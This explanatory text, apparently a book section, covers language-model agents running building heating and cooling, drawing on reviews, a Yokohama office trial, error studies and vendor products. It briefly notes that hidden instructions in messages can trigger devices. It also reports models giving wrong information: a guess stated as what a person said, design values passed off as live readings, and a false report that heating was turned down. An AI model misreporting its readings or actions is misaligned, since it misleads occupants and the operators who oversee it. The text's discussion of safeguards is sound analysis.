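Most of the controllers described so far work with numbers. Google and Trane's plant controller read sensor values and returned settings, and the Colorado thermostats received a new temperature. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can also use a complaint, a repair manual or an instruction such as "keep the fourth floor comfortable until the board meeting ends".

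Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. They conclude that language models help most where information is scattered across sources such as manuals, work orders and thousands of sensors with cryptic names. They still prefer model predictive control and reinforcement learning for the calculations behind heating and cooling. In the study they consider closest to practice, a language model ran a hospital's chillers in a simulation and did 1.9% better than an expert's settings.

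### From a complaint to a setpoint

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to reach the building management system (BMS). That software gives the model a short list of commands, often called tools, for tasks such as reading a sensor, finding out which equipment serves a room or proposing a setpoint. The model can act only through these commands. It writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model decides what to request next.

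Suppose it is 1 °C outside, and at 9:10 someone in an office like the one in the earlier example writes "too cold by the window". The request could pass through seven steps, each of which could include a check.

| Step | Action | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | The model matches the sender to a desk and a heating zone | The sender confirms the room |
| Read | The model requests the temperature, setpoint and valve position | Software rejects old readings and unexpected units |
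| Explain | The model looks for a cause | The model must cite a reading that supports it, or answer "unknown" |
| Propose | The model asks for 22 °C instead of 21 °C until 18:00 | Fixed code tests the range, the size of the change and the end time |
| Approve | An operator accepts, edits or refuses | Large or unusual changes always wait for a person |
| Act | Software sends the setpoint to the BMS | Software reads back the value in effect |
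| Follow up | The model asks the sender whether it helped | A log keeps the message, readings, change and reply |

The third step is harder than it looks. The complaint can be right even if the wall sensor shows 21 °C. If the window glass is at 12 °C and fills 30% of the person's surroundings, while everything else is at 21 °C, the average radiant temperature is 18.3 °C. The person feels roughly the average of the radiant and air temperatures, or 19.7 °C. Raising the setpoint by a degree would use about 3 kWh of heat by evening and might make a colleague on the far side of the room too warm. A blind or a different desk could work better, and if the heating valve is stuck, changing the setpoint won't help.

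The message also leaves out the size of the change and its end time. *OptAgent* (2026) counts the ability to infer missing details from a vague request as an advantage of such agents. This is convenient, but an inferred "2 °C warmer, no end time" looks the same as an instruction a person gave, so the approval screen should mark which values the model filled in.

The limits in the fourth step have to be ordinary code outside the model, like the safety filters described earlier. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that instructions to the model alone cannot enforce comfort limits or equipment capacity. Fixed limits also protect against hostile messages. Researchers have shown that instructions hidden in ordinary messages can trigger smart-home devices, and Neubauer and colleagues found that few building designs guard against this. A complaints inbox accepts text from anyone, so the permitted commands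 should be ones that could do little damage even if a hostile message changed the model's output.

### Six weeks in a Yokohama office

The best field evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025). It took place in a rented 322 m² office in Yokohama, Japan, where seven units heated and cooled one large room, and ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March 2024. Thirty people took part, and about 19 were in the office on an average day. The lead researchers work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners.

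Every two hours during the working day, software sent OpenAI's GPT-4 the temperature near each unit, the weather, the workers' comfort votes from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the results of earlier settings. The prompt also included a rough energy estimate that assumed a unit draws 3 kW when its setpoint is at least 1.5 °C above the room temperature and nothing otherwise. For each unit, the model proposed a setpoint between 18 and 26 °C or proposed switching the unit off. It answered ten times, and the software kept the most common answer. People then checked the settings and entered them by hand.

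On some days, a second model also described a map of where people sat and which areas were warm. In the baseline, the units ran automatically at a constant setpoint of 23 °C.

| | Electricity, compared with the baseline | Discomfort score, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 47.9% lower | 26.4% lower |
| Language model with the map | 35.0% lower | 25.9% lower |

Under the language model alone, electricity use was 42.9 kWh a day, about 39 kWh below the baseline of about 82 kWh. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people, the researchers estimated a larger reduction of 49.5 kWh a day, so milder weather on the AI days does not explain the saving. Running the models cost no more than $3.62 a day, which is less than the price of the saved electricity at most office tariffs.

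The size of the saving is much less certain. If all 30 working days counted, the reported averages imply only about five baseline days. The electricity figures came from the building owner's monthly bills, a coarse source for comparing single days. The baseline setting, a constant 23 °C, is also warm for a winter office, and the model often chose about 20 °C or switched units off once the room had warmed up. A person who set the heating to 20 °C and turned it off when the room was warm enough might have saved much of the same electricity, but the trial did not test this.

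The two versions of the system treated people who didn't vote differently. Without the map, the model sometimes switched off units where people were sitting, because it had received no comfort votes from them. With the map, it kept a window area at 20 °C on a day when it was 1 °C outside, even though nobody there had voted. Some of the extra 13 percentage points saved without the map may therefore have come from leaving non-voters cold. The comfort score doesn't capture this, because it includes only areas where people voted.

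In an early test, the model made a plainer mistake. The researchers asked GPT-4 to cool four rooms to 22 °C and gave it their temperatures. It answered on a scale where −100 meant full cooling:

| Room temperature | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| 19 °C | −30 |
| 23 °C | −20 |
| 25 °C | −60 |
| 20 °C | −20 |

The 19 °C room needed no cooling but got more than the 23 °C room. The model put the rooms in a consistent order in only about 30% of trials. When the researchers added a message from someone in the coldest room who rated their comfort as 5 out of 10, the model replied that the person felt cold and should move to the 25 °C room. It was reasonable to guess that the person felt cold, but the model presented this as something the person had reported.

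Repeated answers to the same question about setpoints varied by around 2 °C, so the software asked ten times. Sawada and colleagues later gave the recorded data to newer models and asked them to justify each setting. A single answer then often came close to the ten-answer average, and Google's Gemini 2.0 was within half a degree of it more than 90% of the time. This comparison measures only consistency, so the settings could still have been wrong.

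The trial tested a language model together with the people who checked it. Because the results don't include the number of proposals those people rejected, the results can't show what the model would have done alone. Neubauer and colleagues found no other live trial of language-model control. Of the 15 control studies in their review, 12 used only simulation, and two of the other three describe the Yokohama experiment.

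### Wrong units and unsupported causes

Newer models make fewer elementary mistakes, but an approver could easily miss some of the errors that remain. In *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, Jung (2026) gave Qwen3.8, a language model small enough to run on a building owner's own computers, tools for searching the building's records and calculating from its sensor data. In a simulated large office, it correctly answered 96% of the questions that the data could settle, such as which zone was warmest.

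The model missed 120 of 2,380 questions across the simulated offices and eight real buildings. It declined to answer 44 of them although the data were available, which is a fairly safe way to fail. It confused occupied with unoccupied hours in 13, and gave a wrong value, room, sign or unit in another 25. A schedule with occupied and unoccupied hours swapped could heat an office all night and leave it cold in the morning, and the error would not be obvious from the sentence reporting the change.

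Another error matters for the second step of the window complaint. When the model had no live setpoint, it sometimes reported the design value stored in the building's records instead. It did this on 8 of the 128 questions that it should have declined, and half of those answers happened to be right. An operator who checked a few of them might think the model was reading the thermostat.

Finding the cause of a fault was much harder. Jung set up pairs of faults that differed in only one reading. For example, a thermostat that had drifted by 1 °C and a schedule that somebody had changed by 1 °C differed only in the scheduled setpoint. Without the deciding reading, the correct answer was that the cause couldn't be determined, but the model named one in 48 of 80 attempts. With the reading, it named the right cause in only 33 of 80, while a simple fixed rule using the same reading got every case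 right.

The test covers four faults and one fairly small model, so the rates won't carry over to the best models of late 2026. The fixed rule's success matters more. For the window complaint, ordinary diagnostic software could check whether the valve moved as commanded, and the language model could explain the result to the person who complained.

Many buildings also lack control points or sensor data that a model could use. In the records of 13 of 37 real buildings, Jung found no control point usable by a model. In the eight buildings tested closely, each of the 104 occupancy sensors showed one unchanging value for a whole year. A model asked to heat only occupied rooms there would receive readings that looked valid but did not show which rooms were occupied.

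He and Jazizadeh (2025) tested a prototype home energy assistant on 120 requests using data from four homes. It correctly handled 86% of device-control requests, 74% of scheduling requests and 49% of requests for cost estimates.

### What Honeywell and Trane sell

Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition in October 2026. The platform combines AI agents with a simulated copy of the building and uses technology from Nvidia and Dell, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). The agents sort alarms, look for failing equipment and help operators test changes that might save energy. They can also coordinate actions across connected systems.

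Customers choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the system at any time. The announcement does not specify how long an override lasts or which actions need approval in semi-autonomous mode. Buyers need a list of those actions because changing a meeting room's temperature by one degree and stopping a chiller should not fall under the same permission.

Honeywell is piloting the product at six named sites: Nvidia's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University in the United States, and two of its own campuses. The announcement includes no results from these pilots. Nvidia supplied technology for the product, so its campus isn't an independent test site, and neither are Honeywell's. Honeywell says its wider Forge platform connects more than 324,000 sites, but that figure doesn't show how many use the new agents.

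Trane instead bought BrainBox AI, a Canadian company that had developed AI for heating and cooling. Trane now sells AI Control, which adjusts equipment directly, and ARIA, a conversational agent. Trane's *Elevate Your Building Operations with Smart Building Artificial Intelligence* describes AI Control as saving energy "without human intervention". Trane Technologies says that ARIA gives facility staff insights and recommendations in more than 14 languages.

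Individual changes by AI Control therefore need no approval, while staff decide what to do with ARIA's advice. This division may be changing. Trane Technologies' *brainboxai lab* describes its work on language-model agents as aiming at "human-in-the-loop automated actions", with mechanisms to limit hallucination (invented content). "Human-in-the-loop" could mean that an operator approves every command or only watches.

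Trane claims that AI Control cuts heating and cooling energy by up to 25%, according to Facilities Dive. This is the seller's own best-case figure. The 2021 trial by Google and Trane is much stronger evidence, but it tested a different controller. BrainBox AI said in February 2025 that its cloud-based BMS, which includes ARIA, was running in over 2,000 buildings. That suggests demand but doesn't measure comfort or savings. None of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reported a language model in sustained routine use.

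### Approval by habit

Vendors sell these products partly as an answer to staff shortages. Juan Picon, head of Honeywell's building automation business, said that owners have to manage more complex buildings, often with fewer skilled staff (Climate Control News, *AI-powered building operations*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, also reports a shortage of heating and cooling workers, and says that only 13% of smaller US commercial buildings have a building automation system, compared with 60% of those above 4,600 m². Small buildings, which are the least likely to employ an engineer, are therefore also the hardest to connect to an AI.

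Having a person approve every setting becomes impractical as the number of rooms grows. The Yokohama system made five rounds of decisions a day for seven units, or 35 settings for one room. Fifty such rooms would produce 1,750 settings a day, and at 20 seconds each an operator would need almost ten hours to check them. The operator would press "accept all", and the approval would no longer catch errors. Even when the list is short, errors can be missed because of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks operators of high-risk systems to guard against.

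The model's explanations may make the habit worse. Sawada and colleagues asked three models to explain their setpoints mathematically, and all three chose the same setpoints but gave different formulas. At most one formula could describe the actual reasoning, yet each would have looked convincing to an operator approving the change. An operator learns more from the current reading, the proposed value, the end time and who else is in the zone than from such a formula.

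Neubauer and colleagues sort decisions by how much the model may do alone: advise, draft something for review, act where stakes are low, or act where safety is involved. No study in their review reached the last level. They count comfort setpoints as low-stakes, which suits most offices but not the flat of an 82-year-old who doesn't notice when it is cold. The model could move a setpoint by up to one degree for a few hours without approval, while an operator reviews only larger changes, anything involving ventilation or hot water, and repeated complaints from the same room. That might leave the operator ten decisions a day, few enough to consider each one.

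The owner can also plant errors to measure how well human approval works, and would learn more from this than from a rule that a human must approve. Suppose the software adds 20 faulty proposals to a month's list and keeps them from reaching the equipment even if the operator approves them. If the operator rejects 12, review stops about 60% of such faults.

An agent that sorts alarms raises a similar problem in reverse, because it decides what the operator doesn't see. Suppose a building produces 200 alarms a day and ten are real. An agent that removes 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones leaves about 19 to read and loses one real alarm every two days. An operator facing all 200 might easily miss more than that. But nobody will know how many real alarms the agent dismisses unless someone regularly checks a sample of the dismissed ones. Fire, gas and freeze alarms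 should bypass the agent.

### Overrides that nobody removes

Manual overrides can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. Suppose an operator answers the window complaint by fixing the example office's heater at 2 kW. When it is 1 °C outside, this holds the room at exactly 21 °C, and the complaint stops. When the weather warms to 11 °C, the same 2 kW heats the room towards 31 °C. If the office has cooling, it switches on to counter the heater, and both use energy while the occupants may notice nothing.

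Many large buildings use BACnet, a communication standard that gives every command one of 16 priorities, with 1 the highest. An operator's manual command normally has priority 8. It overrides commands from schedules and optimising software, which usually have lower priorities, but not the command that protects a compressor's minimum running time, which has priority 6. This order is sensible, but a manual command stays in force until somebody releases it, so it can remain after the operator who made it has left the company.

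A higher-priority command can block a change that a language model writes at priority 10. The building management system accepts the model's request, but the heater stays at 2 kW, and the model wrongly reports to the occupant that it has turned the heating down. Reading back the value in effect, as the Indiana researchers recommended for thermostats, catches the mistake.

Language models are well suited to finding old overrides, because the reason for an override is often in an email or a work order. The model could list every manual command more than a week old, attach any explanation it finds, and ask the responsible person whether to release it. It shouldn't release overrides itself, because someone may have forced a fan off to protect a failing bearing, or fixed a valve open to keep a pipe from freezing, and the reason may not be in any record the model can read. For new overrides, the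 BMS can prompt the operator for a reason and an end date when they make the change. This takes a few seconds, and the operator still remembers the reason.
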